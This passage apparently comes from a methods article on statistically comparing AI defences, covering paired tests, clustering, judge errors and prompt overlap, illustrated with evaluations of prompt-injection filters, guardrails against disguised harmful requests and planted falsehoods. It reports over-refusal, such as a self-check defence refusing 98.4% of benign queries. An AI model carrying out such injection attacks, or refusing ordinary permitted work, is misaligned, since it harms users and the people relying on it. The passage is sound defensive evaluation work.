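| Bootstrap | 0.9 points | 79% | 5.2 points |
| Exact | 1.1 points | 76% | 10.2 points |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.1 points | 76% | 10.6 points |

All five kept false positives within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. The exact and corrected versions were about 3 points less powerful, which a team could make up for with roughly 10% more prompts. These differences are smaller than those Fagerland and colleagues found with 100 pairs or fewer. But Kotawala's models got between 50% and 90% of questions right. If both defences stop 98% or 99% of attacks, even 500 prompts will produce few discordant pairs, so the small-sample results are the better guide.

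Kotawala also tried the formula on real data, using three pairs of models with differences of 6 to 10 points. For each pair, he calculated N*, then drew that many questions at random and ran McNemar's test, repeating the draw and test 1,000 times. The test was significant in 80–83% of trials, close to the 80% target. With a fifth fewer questions the rate fell to 69–72%, and with a fifth more it rose to 88–89%.

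Many sample-size calculators handle only independent samples, so a user might adapt the answer to paired data by multiplying it by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the paired outcomes. This works if the calculator's answer accounts for the variance of both samples. If it accounts for only one, the result is about half the number of prompts needed.

For success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the correct number of prompts is 1,028. Kotawala reports that three of five sources, a standard textbook formula and two software packages, gave a starting figure of 736, and the shortcut of taking 70% of it gives 515. Two independent samples would need about 1,470 prompts each, and 70% of that is about 1,030. Entering 65% and 60% into a sample-size calculator shows whether its starting figure is about 736 or about 1,470.

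In the 200-prompt example, the mistake would lead the team to run about 98 prompts. Halving N* cuts the power to detect the difference from 80% to about 50%. Kotawala shows that the mistake is easy to make but doesn't show that published evaluations contain it.

### Leaderboards under the same standard

Kotawala then asked whether public leaderboards have enough questions to support their rankings. He called a comparison unresolved if the test had fewer than N* questions, with the observed difference used as δ. For five small open models on four tests, 11 of the 40 comparisons were unresolved. These were all seven with differences of 2 points or less and four of the ten with differences between 2 and 5 points. All 23 comparisons with differences above 5 points were resolved. For the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test with 12,032 questions, four of the nine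 pairs of models with adjacent ranks were unresolved.

Two of the MMLU-Pro comparisons show that the number of questions needed depends on more than the size of the difference. The models ranked second and third were 1.7 points apart, and resolving that difference takes 778 questions. The models ranked fifth and sixth were 1.9 points apart, but resolving that difference takes 5,787 questions. The second pair needs more because its models had different outcomes on 3,134 questions, compared with 360 for the first pair.

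Across the 40 comparisons, an unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one (range 1.33 to 5.39). Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula already accounts for the pairing by subtracting the covariance, so the reduction is relative to a formula that ignores the pairing, not to Miller's.

A difference can be statistically significant and still count as "unresolved", because meeting the target takes a difference of 2.80 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. For example, the comparison between the eighth and ninth models on MMLU-Pro had a p-value of 0.008 but was unresolved because N* was 13,086.

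Other reanalyses also found that many rankings lack support. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 claims that one provider's model was better than the next-ranked model from another provider. Only three passed even an uncorrected test. Because that leaderboard ranks 395 models in one list, neighbours are usually almost tied, so the failure rate can't be compared with Kotawala's. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, found that close rankings of AI agents were often unresolved. These failure rates don't predict how a comparison of two defences will turn out. The reanalyses are more useful for showing that a difference of a point or two can take thousands of prompts to establish.

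Using the observed difference as δ is open to Hoenig and Heisey's 2001 objection that power calculated from the observed effect only restates the p-value. A result with a p-value of 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50%, so every non-significant result looks underpowered. Kotawala concedes that, for a single comparison, his measure adds no information to the p-value. He replies that N* shows how large a benchmark would have to be to detect a difference of the displayed size, and that he doesn't use it to argue that a ranking is true or false.

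That reply answers the logical objection, but a practical one remains, because the observed difference can be far from the true one. In one of the 40 comparisons, b was 121 and c was 120, which makes N* about 2.4 million. If one discordant question had gone the other way, making the counts 122 and 119, N* would have been about 270,000. The same problem affects the 200-prompt example, where N* equals the number of prompts the team ran. If the true difference is 5 points, the team needed 400. It is safer to set δ before the run to the smallest difference that would change the team's decision.

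### Prompts that come in clusters

The formula assumes that prompts are drawn independently. Attack panels often violate this assumption because the same request appears under several jailbreaks, or one jailbreak template wraps many requests. Pairing only partly solves this. If a template beats both defences, its prompts are concordant and drop out of the test. But if it beats only A, all its prompts add to b together, so 20 discordant prompts may amount to two or three independent pieces of evidence.

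The usual correction is to multiply N* by the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of prompts in a cluster. ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike the +1, −1 and 0 scores are within a cluster, from 0 (no more alike than scores in different clusters) to 1 (identical). Suppose a panel has 40 requests, each under five jailbreaks, and the ICC is 0.2. The design effect is 1.8, so the 200 prompts give about as much information as 111 independent ones. Matching 200 independent prompts would take 360 prompts (72 requests under five jailbreaks each).

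Even a small ICC matters when clusters are large. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro as clusters, with an average of 859 questions each. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the ICC was only 0.036, but N* rose from 433 to 13,621. The number of unresolved pairs rose from four to six out of nine. When Kotawala redrew the 14 subjects at random 1,000 times, the number was five or six in all but one of the redraws.

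The result depends on the choice of clusters. Splitting each subject in half left five pairs unresolved, and grouping questions by difficulty left all nine unresolved, though Kotawala measured difficulty from the same models' answers. The correction is unnecessary if the claim is only about which model is better on these 14 subjects, because the subjects then don't need to be treated as a sample. Claims about defences usually need it, because an attacker isn't limited to the templates in a panel.

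McNemar's test can't account for clusters, but a bootstrap can if it redraws whole clusters. With 40 requests, each redraw picks 40 requests at random, with repeats, and includes every prompt built on them. Redrawing individual prompts would treat five versions of one request as five separate observations, which usually makes the interval too narrow. The software in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) redraws whole clusters. Miller instead gives a formula for the standard error. It subtracts the average score from each prompt's score, adds up the differences within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, and divides the square root of the sum of these squares by the number of prompts. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for clusters tripled the standard error of a single model's score.

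*Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (Ramachandra and Li, 2026) applies the method to passport fraud. It compares two instructions for a model that detects document photos blending two people's faces, one written by hand and one selected on separate data. The test used 120 attacks, three for each of 40 people, with each person's three made by different blending methods. The hand-written instruction missed 70.0% of the attacks and the selected one missed 19.2%, a difference of 50.8 percentage points. Resampling people, with each person's three attacks kept together, gave a 95% interval of 43.3 to 58.3 points. The selected instruction did better on 37 of the 40 people and tied on the other three.

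Treating the 120 attacks as independent would have given a slightly wider interval, at least 42 to 60 points, whereas it usually gives a narrower one. The main reason is that every person supplied one attack of each kind, so resampling people keeps the mix of easy and hard attacks constant. Clusters therefore don't always add uncertainty, and a team can't know the direction of the effect without doing the calculation.

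### Running each prompt more than once

A team with few prompts can run each one several times. Averaging over the runs reduces the uncertainty from the model's varying responses to the same prompt, but not the uncertainty from which prompts are on the panel. Miller recommended repeated runs in 2024 without measuring how much they help on real tests. Wang later measured this and found that variation between responses to the same prompt is usually the larger source of uncertainty when two models answer the same questions.

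HumanEval, a coding test, has 164 problems. For models that solve about half of them, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated runs of each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang used only tests of correctness, so these gains are untested for attack results. Averages are graded scores, so the team would need a permutation test instead of McNemar's. Counting ten runs of one prompt as ten prompts would be a clustering mistake.

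The team can also remove the variation by setting the model's *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Miller advises against this unless the team wants to know how the model behaves at that setting. An attack that succeeds 60% of the time at the normal temperature may succeed every time at zero, which changes the attack success rate itself. The team also can no longer gain precision by averaging.

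### Many comparisons, and early looks at the results

A team comparing several defences has to guard against chance findings across all the comparisons. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 cut-off by the number of comparisons. Holm's correction, used in the three-defence example, gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. The team compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its cut-off.

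Holm's method can relax the cut-off safely because only comparisons between equally good defences can produce false findings. If there are k such comparisons, at least k comparisons remain when the procedure reaches the first of them, so the cut-off is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k p-values falls below 0.05/k is at most 5%, however the comparisons are related.

Chandrahas applied Holm's correction to nine models' published scores on a test of 14,042 questions, counting all 36 pairs. Three of the eight differences between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant, though an ordinary unpaired test gives each of them a p-value between 0.01 and 0.03. Results for individual questions weren't public, so Chandrahas could not use the pairing, which might have made some of the three significant. Pairing doesn't always help that much. When Mandujano Reyes compared six models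 on 1,497 shared questions, five of the 15 pairs were significant with or without pairing, and only three remained so after Holm's correction.

Stronger effects are less sensitive to the correction. Of the 63 significant results in *SudoBench*, 51 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 90 tests.

The sample-size formula must also use the stricter cut-off. At 80% power with a Bonferroni correction, comparing three defences takes about 1.3 times as many prompts, and comparing six takes about 1.8 times as many. The 200 prompts in the example become about 267 and 364. Holm's correction never needs more prompts than Bonferroni's. For Kotawala's 40 comparisons the factor is 2.11, which raises the number of unresolved pairs from 11 to 14. Comparisons that a team ran but didn't report also count towards the correction. Yang and Chen show that if a provider privately tests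 several versions of a model and submits the best, the correct cut-off depends on the number of versions and how similar they were, which outsiders can't know.

Testing repeatedly as results arrive causes the same kind of problem. Suppose two defences are equally good, and a team runs the exact test after every discordant prompt, stopping once the p-value falls below 0.05. The team has about an 11% chance of announcing a difference by the twentieth discordant prompt, compared with about 4% if it tests only once, after the twentieth. With no limit on the number of tests, it would eventually announce a difference that doesn't exist.

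The simplest solution is to fix the number of prompts in advance and test once. A team that wants to keep looking can use a *sequential test*, which stays valid whenever it stops. Kotawala's version works like a series of bets against a fair coin. The team starts with one unit of money and bets on which defence each discordant prompt will go against. If the defences are equally good, the bets have no expected profit, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore announce a difference as soon as it does. The amount after b and c discordant prompts is the average, over many possible values of θ, of

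θᵇ(1 − θ)ᶜ / (1/2)ᵇ⁺ᶜ

where θ is the probability that a discordant prompt goes against A.

The freedom to stop at any point roughly doubles the number of prompts needed. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that the number of unresolved pairs rose from four to five, and the extra pair had an ordinary p-value of 0.00006. In the 200-prompt example, with 20 discordant prompts against A and 6 against B, the money would stand at about 11 units. The exact p-value of 0.009 is convincing if the team planned to stop at 200 prompts, but 11 units would not be enough if the team had been checking as it went and could have stopped earlier or later.

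## Experiments that compare defences and protocols on the same prompts

### Two filters on 5,000 records

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read, such as a web page or the description of a software tool. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) ran three configurations of their filter on the same 5,000 records. The first used only text-matching rules. The second combined rules with a comparison to known examples, and could allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. The third added a language model to the second to review some of the referrals.

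They compared the rules with the pipeline record by record, counting a referral as a detection:

| Records | Flagged only by the rules | Flagged only by the pipeline | Rules, total flagged | Pipeline, total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,479 malicious | 50 | 1,223 | 61.1% | 94.8% |
| 1,521 benign | 57 | 143 | 6.0% | 11.7% |

McNemar's test with the continuity correction gives a chi-square of 36.1 for the benign records and about 1,079 for the malicious ones, so chance explains neither difference. The pipeline catches far more attacks and raises more false alarms. But its rules differed from the set the authors had tested alone, and they discovered this only by comparing individual records. The 1,173 extra detections therefore don't show what the pipeline's other stages contribute.

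Adding the reviewing model produced no discordant pairs. It turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, but the scoring rule counts both as detections. If only blocks counted, the two pipelines would differ on all 1,492 records, always in the same direction. The pipeline without a reviewer would then detect 0.8% of malicious texts, because it refers 68.5% of all traffic to a person. A team whose defence has three outcomes should decide before the run which of them count as success.

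### What else differs between the two runs

Pairing ensures that both defences face the same requests, but other things can still differ or distort the comparison. About two thirds of the 5,000 records consist of a text inside one of five fixed wrappers that imitate exchanges with a software tool. Four of the wrappers appear only around malicious texts, and the fifth appears only around benign ones. Nearly all of the wrapped texts also appear in the set without a wrapper, so the pipeline's verdicts on these texts can be compared with and without the wrapper.

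| Pairs | Flagged only without the wrapper | Flagged only with it | Flagged without it | Flagged with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 747 benign | 139 | 5 | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| 2,493 malicious | 25 | 324 | 86.0% | 98.0% |

The wrapper moved verdicts towards the correct label in both groups. A rule that reads only the wrapper would catch 72.8% of the malicious records with no false alarms, which is better than the paper's 93 text-matching patterns. Some pairs share a source text, but counting by source gave the same direction. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, the pipeline detects 85.8% of attacks and flags 21.1% of benign texts. Its results on the full set look much better partly because of how the set was built.

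An evaluator can also give a defence information that it would not have in real use. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails, which are separate classifiers that block a prompt before it reaches the model. The attacks were disguised harmful requests, with 100 prompts in each condition. An evaluator can pass the guardrail either the disguised prompt or the plain request behind it, but a real defender has only the disguised prompt.

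In one of these comparisons, the attack success rate was 57% with no guardrail, 48% when the guardrail read the disguised prompt, and 1% when it read the plain request. In exact McNemar tests, the 9-point reduction was not significant and the 56-point reduction was highly significant. Across two models and two kinds of disguise, the guardrail lowered attack success by 9 to 20 points in the realistic set-up, where it read the disguised prompt, and by 38 to 59 points in the unrealistic one, where it read the plain request.

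On the same two models, the gap was smaller for ECSO, a defence that makes the model recheck its own answer when a prompt includes a picture, but it reached 60 points on one commercial model. Zhang and colleagues ran the same disguised prompts with and without an irrelevant picture. In the most extreme case, adding the picture cut attack success from 68% to 5% when ECSO's checks used the plain request. When the checks used only what the attacker had sent, adding the picture cut attack success by 3 points, which was not significant.

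The paper doesn't give discordant counts, but readers can work some of them out. A 63-point drop on 100 prompts with an exact p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ fits only a split of 64 to 1. This is very strong evidence of a difference, but the difference comes from a set-up that no real defender could use. One comparison in the same series, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, was untestable because it had no discordant pairs. Attack success was 0% both with and without the picture, largely because the provider's own filter returned empty responses.

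The paper's title refers to the share of refusals that come from the guardrail. When a model is protected, either the guardrail blocks a prompt or the model itself declines. The guardrail replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, so an evaluator can count the two kinds of refusal separately. One guardrail produced 41–45% of the refusals when it read disguised prompts and 99% when it read the plain requests. It produced none when the request was inside a picture, because it could read only text.

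Comparing two defences without an undefended run can hide how much of a good score comes from the model itself. In a test with requests inside pictures, one model's setup refused all 100 requests with a guardrail that reads images and 91 with one that reads only text. The image-reading guardrail made 99 of its 100 refusals, while the text-only guardrail made none, so all 91 came from the model. On a model that refuses less, the same attacks succeeded 60% of the time with no defence, 59% with the text-only guardrail and 2% with the image-reading one. A third run on the same prompts, with no defence, would measure the model's contribution.

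### Averages over several models

Comparing protocols raises the same problems as comparing defences. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same test items in four ways. The models answered directly, reasoned in steps with simple tools (the ReAct protocol), revised their answers after criticism from a second copy of themselves, or used map-reduce, which splits a task into parts and combines the results. This produced 60,112 scored answers, with each item appearing up to 24 times. Because of this repetition, Gringras used a regression and a bootstrap that kept all the answers to an item together, instead of McNemar's test.

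Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points on average, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 8.1. ReAct and the critic each lowered it by 0.8 points. Both 0.8-point drops were statistically significant but within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating protocols as equivalent.

The average for map-reduce combines effects in opposite directions. On questions that tested whether a model would agree with the user's opinion, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse under map-reduce and Llama 4 Maverick did 18.8 points better. Map-reduce also changed the task, because most items were multiple-choice and splitting them usually removed the answer options before the model worked on the parts. In a separate experiment, changing multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones moved some safety scores by 5 to 20 points, so part of the 7.3-point drop may come from the change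 in format.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, found a similar split between models and published the discordant counts. They gave six models 902 questions about recent events, each with a passage that supported a false answer. A baseline prompt told the model to give the answer it believed if the passage contradicted its own knowledge. A "Verify" prompt told the model to check whether the passage was reliable, but to use the passage as the main basis for its answer. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer under only one of the two prompts.

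| Model | Only under the baseline | Only under Verify | Change in false answers | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 3 | 123 | +13.3 points | < 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 9 | −0.1 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 15 | −0.8 | 0.324 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36 | 10 | −2.9 | < 0.001 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 116 | 12 | −11.5 | < 0.001 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 133 | 29 | −11.5 | < 0.001 |

Verify reduced false answers by about 2 points on average, but it gave much worse results with o4-mini, so the average would have misled a team using that model. For GPT-4.1 mini, the 95% interval runs from about −1.1 to 0.8 points, which rules out any large effect.

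Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check. Compared with the baseline, it added 136 false answers from o4-mini and removed none. Switching from that prompt to Verify removed 18 and added 2. For Llama 4 Maverick, the first change added 54 and removed none, while the second removed 159 and added 1. Giving the passage priority seems to increase false answers and asking for a check seems to reduce them, but the relative size of these effects varies by model. The prompts also differ in wording, and Lai and Huang describe the comparisons as exploratory and not corrected for multiple testing.

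### A filter that seemed to help the attacker

*Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) tests defences against web pages that carry false claims. Its 247 queries are harmless, but one of the sources the model reads for each query contains a planted falsehood. A judge scores the answer 1 if it repeats the false claim outright, 0.5 if it hedges or also gives the truth, and 0 if it is correct. One of the defences is Granite Guardian, an IBM classifier used to remove passages it flags as harmful before the model reads them.

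Averaged over three models, Granite Guardian lowered attack success from 55.7% to 54.0%, which was not significant. But on Llama 4 Scout, attack success rose from 54.7% to 56.9%. With the filter, scores were worse on 74 queries and better on 57. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the filter amplified the attack, and suggest that it removed honest passages that contradicted the false claim.

They don't report a test of that split. An exact sign test gives a p-value of about 0.16 (the uncorrected chi-square form gives 0.14). Net harm is possible, but these counts are weak evidence for it.

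The choice of cut-off matters even more. The published totals imply that if any score above 0 counts as a successful attack, 29 queries got worse and 49 got better, which favours the filter with an exact p-value of about 0.03. If only a score of 1 counts, successes rose from 89 to 120, which counts against the filter with a p-value below 0.01. The number of half scores fell from 92 to 41 as queries moved to both ends of the scale.

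Granite Guardian probably didn't cause most of these changes. It removed about 0.6% of some 2,780 passages, or roughly 17, so it can have altered the sources for at most about 17 queries. For more than 100 of the 131 queries whose scores changed, the model seems to have received the same text in both runs. Random variation would explain many of the changes, but it would not normally halve the number of half scores. Something else may have changed between the runs, such as how readily the judge used the middle of the scale.

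### Noise, and running the same defence twice

Models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers at each step of a calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. That small difference can change one word of the answer, and the rest may then diverge. Kübler and colleagues note that the output can depend on the hardware, the software and the other requests in the same batch. They cite work on reasoning models in which changes that should have had no effect moved accuracy by up to 9%.

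Their paired test is robust to this kind of noise. It flagged none of the changes that should in theory leave a model's quality intact, even though individual scores flipped, and it detected real drops as small as 0.3 points. Random flips add to b and c about equally, while a real loss adds mainly to one of them. Detecting such small drops requires a very large question set. With 25,000 questions, for example, a 0.3-point drop is a net loss of 75 correct answers, which is significant in a one-sided test if no more than about 2,000 answers flip. On a panel of 200 prompts, a 0.3-point drop is less than one prompt.

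The simplest way to measure noise is to run the same defence twice and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues' results include ten such comparisons, because ECSO does nothing when there is no picture, so running it on text alone repeats the undefended run. Between 0 and 28 of the 100 verdicts changed in each repeat, but the attack success rate never moved by more than 7 points. In the repeat with 28 changes, 15 went one way and 13 the other. None of the ten repeats differed significantly from the undefended run in an exact test. The closest was a split of 7 to 1, with a p-value of 0.07.

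A rerun shows how many discordant pairs to expect when nothing has changed. If A and B differ on 26 prompts and two runs of A differ on 20, most of the disagreement is probably noise. Balanced noise doesn't bias the result, but it makes real differences harder to detect. Adding ten noisy prompts to each side of a 20–6 split makes it 30–16, and the chi-square p-value rises from 0.006 to about 0.04. For Granite Guardian, a second undefended run would have shown how many of the 131 changes occur without any filter.

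A provider may update its model between the two runs, which can shift many outcomes in the same direction. McNemar's test cannot distinguish that shift from a difference between the defences. When Zhang and colleagues repeated 18 conditions on different days, attack success rates differed by up to 10 percentage points, with a median difference of 2. Alternating between the two defences in one session reduces this risk.

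The order of the prompts can matter too. The pipeline that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested used different thresholds for roughly its first 50 requests. It blocked some malicious texts early in the run, but when the same texts came up again later, it only referred them to a person. A defence that adjusts itself as it runs needs to be reset before each comparison and, ideally, run several times with the prompts in different orders.

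Repeated runs of a prompt don't count as new prompts. Suppose a team runs 20 prompts ten times each under defences A and B. Three prompts always succeed against A and never against B, one does the reverse, and the other 16 always have the same outcome under both. Counting every run as a pair gives b = 30 and c = 10, with an exact p-value of about 0.002. Counting each prompt once gives b = 3 and c = 1, with a p-value of 0.625.

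Pairing individual runs is also arbitrary. The fourth output under A is no more related to the fourth under B than to the ninth, and shuffling the runs would usually change b and c. The team should average the runs for each prompt under each defence and subtract one average from the other. A prompt that succeeds in seven runs out of ten under A and two out of ten under B gets a difference of 0.5, and a permutation test can use these differences. If attackers can retry, the team might instead count a prompt as a success when any of the ten runs succeeds. That gives a yes/no outcome, so McNemar's test applies again.

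### Errors by the judge

Part of the noise comes from the judge. In two of the reruns by Zhang and colleagues, all 100 responses matched the originals character for character, but the judge changed its verdict on 3 of them in one rerun and 7 in the other.

Suppose a judge correctly marks a share s of successful attacks and wrongly marks a share f of failed ones. If the true attack success rate is p, the measured rate is

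sp + f(1 − p)

When s and f are the same for both defences, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (s − f). With s at 90% and f at 5%, a true difference of 7 points shrinks to about 6. Errors that occur at the same rates for both defences make a real difference harder to detect but don't create a false one.

Judge errors that depend on the style of the output can create a false difference between defences. Suppose that under both defences the true attack success rate is 10% and the judge catches 90% of successes. Defence A gives short refusals, and the judge wrongly marks 2% of its harmless outputs as successes. Defence B gives long explanations of why a request is dangerous, and the judge wrongly marks 8% of its harmless outputs. B then appears 5.4 points worse. McNemar's test can't correct this, and a larger panel only makes the false difference more statistically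 significant.

Gringras found that the scoring method could change the conclusions. Using keywords instead of a language model to detect refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. In tests of commercial agent frameworks, a programming error in the scoring produced a false gap of 48 points. Gringras found the error by reading the raw responses alongside their scores.

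Changing the judge can also alter the apparent size of a benefit. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the same stored responses with a stricter judge, attack success rates fell by an average of 12.3 points for undefended models, but by no more than 2 points for a defence whose rates were already near zero. The judges disagreed mainly about incomplete answers. In one comparison, the reduction attributed to ECSO shrank from 73 points to 63. Every significant comparison had the same direction under both judges, so the conclusions about which condition was safer are more reliable than the exact rates.

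Checking a judge against people helps only if the sample covers both defences. Zheng and colleagues had two people score 150 answers. The judge agreed with one of them on 124 and with the other on 137, while the two people agreed with each other on 123. This suggests the judge is reliable in general, but all 150 answers came from undefended models, so the check doesn't show whether the judge was equally accurate on answers produced behind a filter. A better check would include outputs from both defences and hide from the human scorers which defence produced each one. Gringras hid this information from the judge as well, by removing traces of the protocol from responses before scoring.

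### Benign prompts

A defence that refuses everything will get the best score in any comparison that uses only attack prompts. NeMo Self-Check, one of the defences in Counter-GEO-Bench, prompts the model to check whether its draft answer follows from the sources and replaces the answer with a refusal if it doesn't. On Llama 4 Scout it reduced attack success from 54.7% to 0.4%, by far the best result in the benchmark, but it also refused 98.4% of the same queries when the sources contained no false claims.

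Less extreme cases are easier to miss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave fewer false answers under the Verify prompt, mostly because it declined to answer. Of 1,802 questions about recent events, it stopped giving the false answer on 247, and it declined to answer 243 of those. Its accuracy when the passages were true also fell, from 71.6% to 56.0%.

Benign prompts therefore need a paired table of their own, with a wrong refusal as the outcome. Combining them with the attack prompts would let extra refusals cancel out extra protection. Zhang and colleagues give figures for two text guardrails on the same prompts, 100 of each kind:

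| Prompts | Blocked by WildGuard | Blocked by Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 81 |
| Benign but likely to be mistaken for harmful | 78 | 10 |
| Ordinary benign | 13 | 1 |

The paper doesn't test these guardrails against each other, but its counts are enough for McNemar's test. WildGuard blocked every harmful prompt, including the 19 that Llama Guard missed, so all 19 discordant pairs favour WildGuard and the exact p-value is about 0.000004. On the ordinary benign prompts, the discordant counts must be either 12 and 0 or 13 and 1, so the p-value is below 0.002 in Llama Guard's favour. WildGuard blocked six times as many of the difficult benign prompts as of the ordinary ones.

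WildGuard stops significantly more attacks than Llama Guard but also wrongly blocks significantly more harmless prompts. The choice between them depends on how common attacks are and how harmful each kind of error is. If 100 of every 100,000 prompts were attacks like these and the rest were harmless, WildGuard would stop about 19 more attacks and wrongly block about 12,000 more harmless prompts.

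## Experiments that change the split: how overlap inflates a result

When developers have already worked with some of the held-out prompts, the size of the error depends on how many they used and how much better the defence does on those prompts. If f is the fraction of the held-out panel that also appeared in development, the score on the whole panel is

f × (score on seen prompts) + (1 − f) × (score on new prompts)

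The team wants to know the score on new prompts. Subtracting it leaves the inflation:

f × (score on seen prompts − score on new prompts)

Suppose a filter blocks 98% of the attacks its developers tuned it on and 70% of new ones, and 30% of the held-out prompts were also used in tuning. The measured block rate is then 78.4% instead of 70%, and the measured attack success rate is 21.6% instead of 30%.

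The inflation can't be larger than f, so a 2% overlap adds at most 2 percentage points. Even a large overlap doesn't inflate the result if the defence does equally well on overlapping and non-overlapping prompts, which is plausible for a system prompt that nobody revised in response to the results.

The formula attributes the whole difference between the two groups to development, but the shared prompts may be easier. Famous attacks appear in many collections, and most defences stop them. A second defence whose developers never saw the prompts can help separate these explanations, because its results show how hard each group is.

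### Why pairing gives no protection

Suppose a team compares an untuned defence A with a tuned defence B on 120 prompts. B's developers had used 40 of the prompts, and the other 80 are new to both defences.

| Prompts | Attack succeeds only under A (b) | Attack succeeds only under B (c) | B's advantage | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 new | 7 | 7 | 0 points | 1 |
| 40 seen in tuning | 12 | 0 | 30 points | 0.0005 |
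| All 120 | 19 | 7 | 10 points | 0.029 |

The inflation formula applies to the gap between two defences as well as to a single score. A third of the panel is shared, and B's advantage is 30 points on the shared prompts and zero on the new ones. Overlap therefore inflates the gap by a third of 30, or 10 points, which is B's entire apparent advantage.

As in the earlier 200-prompt example, the p-value is correct, and pairing doesn't account for the overlap because only B's developers had seen some of the prompts. Chance is a poor explanation for B's lead on this panel, but these data give no evidence that B would do better than A against an attacker with new prompts.

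A larger panel with the same share of old prompts makes the problem worse. With 1,200 prompts and a split of 190 to 70, the chi-square statistic would rise from 5.5 to 55, even though the advantage on new prompts would still be zero.

On the 80 new prompts, the 95% interval for the difference between the defences runs from about −9 to 9 points, so these prompts don't prove that the defences are equally good. The contrast between the shared and new prompts is stronger evidence, because Fisher's exact test, which compares two sets of counts, gives a p-value of about 0.006 for the difference between a 12–0 split and a 7–7 split. The team can make this comparison only if it knows which prompts are shared, and finding them is often the hardest step.

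Tuning A on the same 40 prompts would not necessarily make the comparison fair. The inflation cancels only if it is equal for both defences, and a flexible classifier can usually memorise more than a simple rule.

### Training, tuning and choosing

A held-out prompt can influence a defence most directly through training. If developers train a filter on the prompt, the filter can memorise it or pick up incidental features of its wording. This can happen without obvious copying, because safety datasets often contain many versions of one request. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) trains classifiers to judge whether a response is harmful. Sixteen models answered every question in its data, so one question can appear 16 times or more, and a random split of the rows would put it on both sides of the split. The project therefore keeps all the rows for a question together. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark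 for prompt-injection detectors, keeps each original prompt together with all its paraphrases and disguised versions.

The simplest kind of tuning is setting a filter's threshold, the score above which it blocks a prompt. Suppose a team sets the threshold just above the highest score among 100 benign prompts. The filter blocks none of them, so its measured false-alarm rate is zero. But a new benign prompt of the same kind has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so the true rate averages about 1%. With only 20 benign prompts, it averages nearly 5%. A system prompt can be fitted to the panel more closely than a threshold, which is only a single number, because the team can add a sentence for every attack that got through.

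Choosing the best of several finished defences can inflate a result even without training or tuning. Suppose a team has ten defences, each with a true attack success rate of 20%, and scores each on 50 prompts. The standard error of each score is √(0.2 × 0.8/50), or 5.7 percentage points. If the ten scores are independent and normally distributed, the best is on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean, so the winning defence looks about 8.7 points better than it is. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 8.3 points. The team would report an attack success rate of 11% or 12% when the true rate is 20%.

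The general approximation for equally good candidates is

κ × σ × √(1 − ρ)

where σ is the standard error of one score and ρ is the correlation between the candidates' scores. κ depends on the number of candidates: it is 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. A positive correlation reduces the inflation for the same reason that pairing reduces the uncertainty of a difference. Ten versions of one filter, tested on the same prompts, might have a correlation of 0.5, which would reduce the inflation from 8.7 points to about 6. Using 200 prompts instead of 50 would halve the inflation.

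Public leaderboards select the best of many entries, which inflates the top score. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this inflation at between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate is 0.9 points for the two tied leaders out of 173 entries. The formula for 173 equal and independent entries would give about 5 points. Real entries differ in quality and tend to solve the same tasks, so the example of ten equal defences is close to a worst case.

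Xu and colleagues also tested their correction by using half the tasks to rank the models and the other half to score them again. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.4 points without the correction and 0.7 with it. They note that keeping a benchmark private doesn't prevent this inflation, because it comes from chance, not from anyone knowing the questions.

### When a system rewrites its own instructions

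Automated prompt writing involves both tuning and choosing. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small language models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. In each round the model wrote four versions, and the system kept the best if it beat the current instruction on a fixed selection set. Hu and Tang then scored the final instruction on 600 other items.

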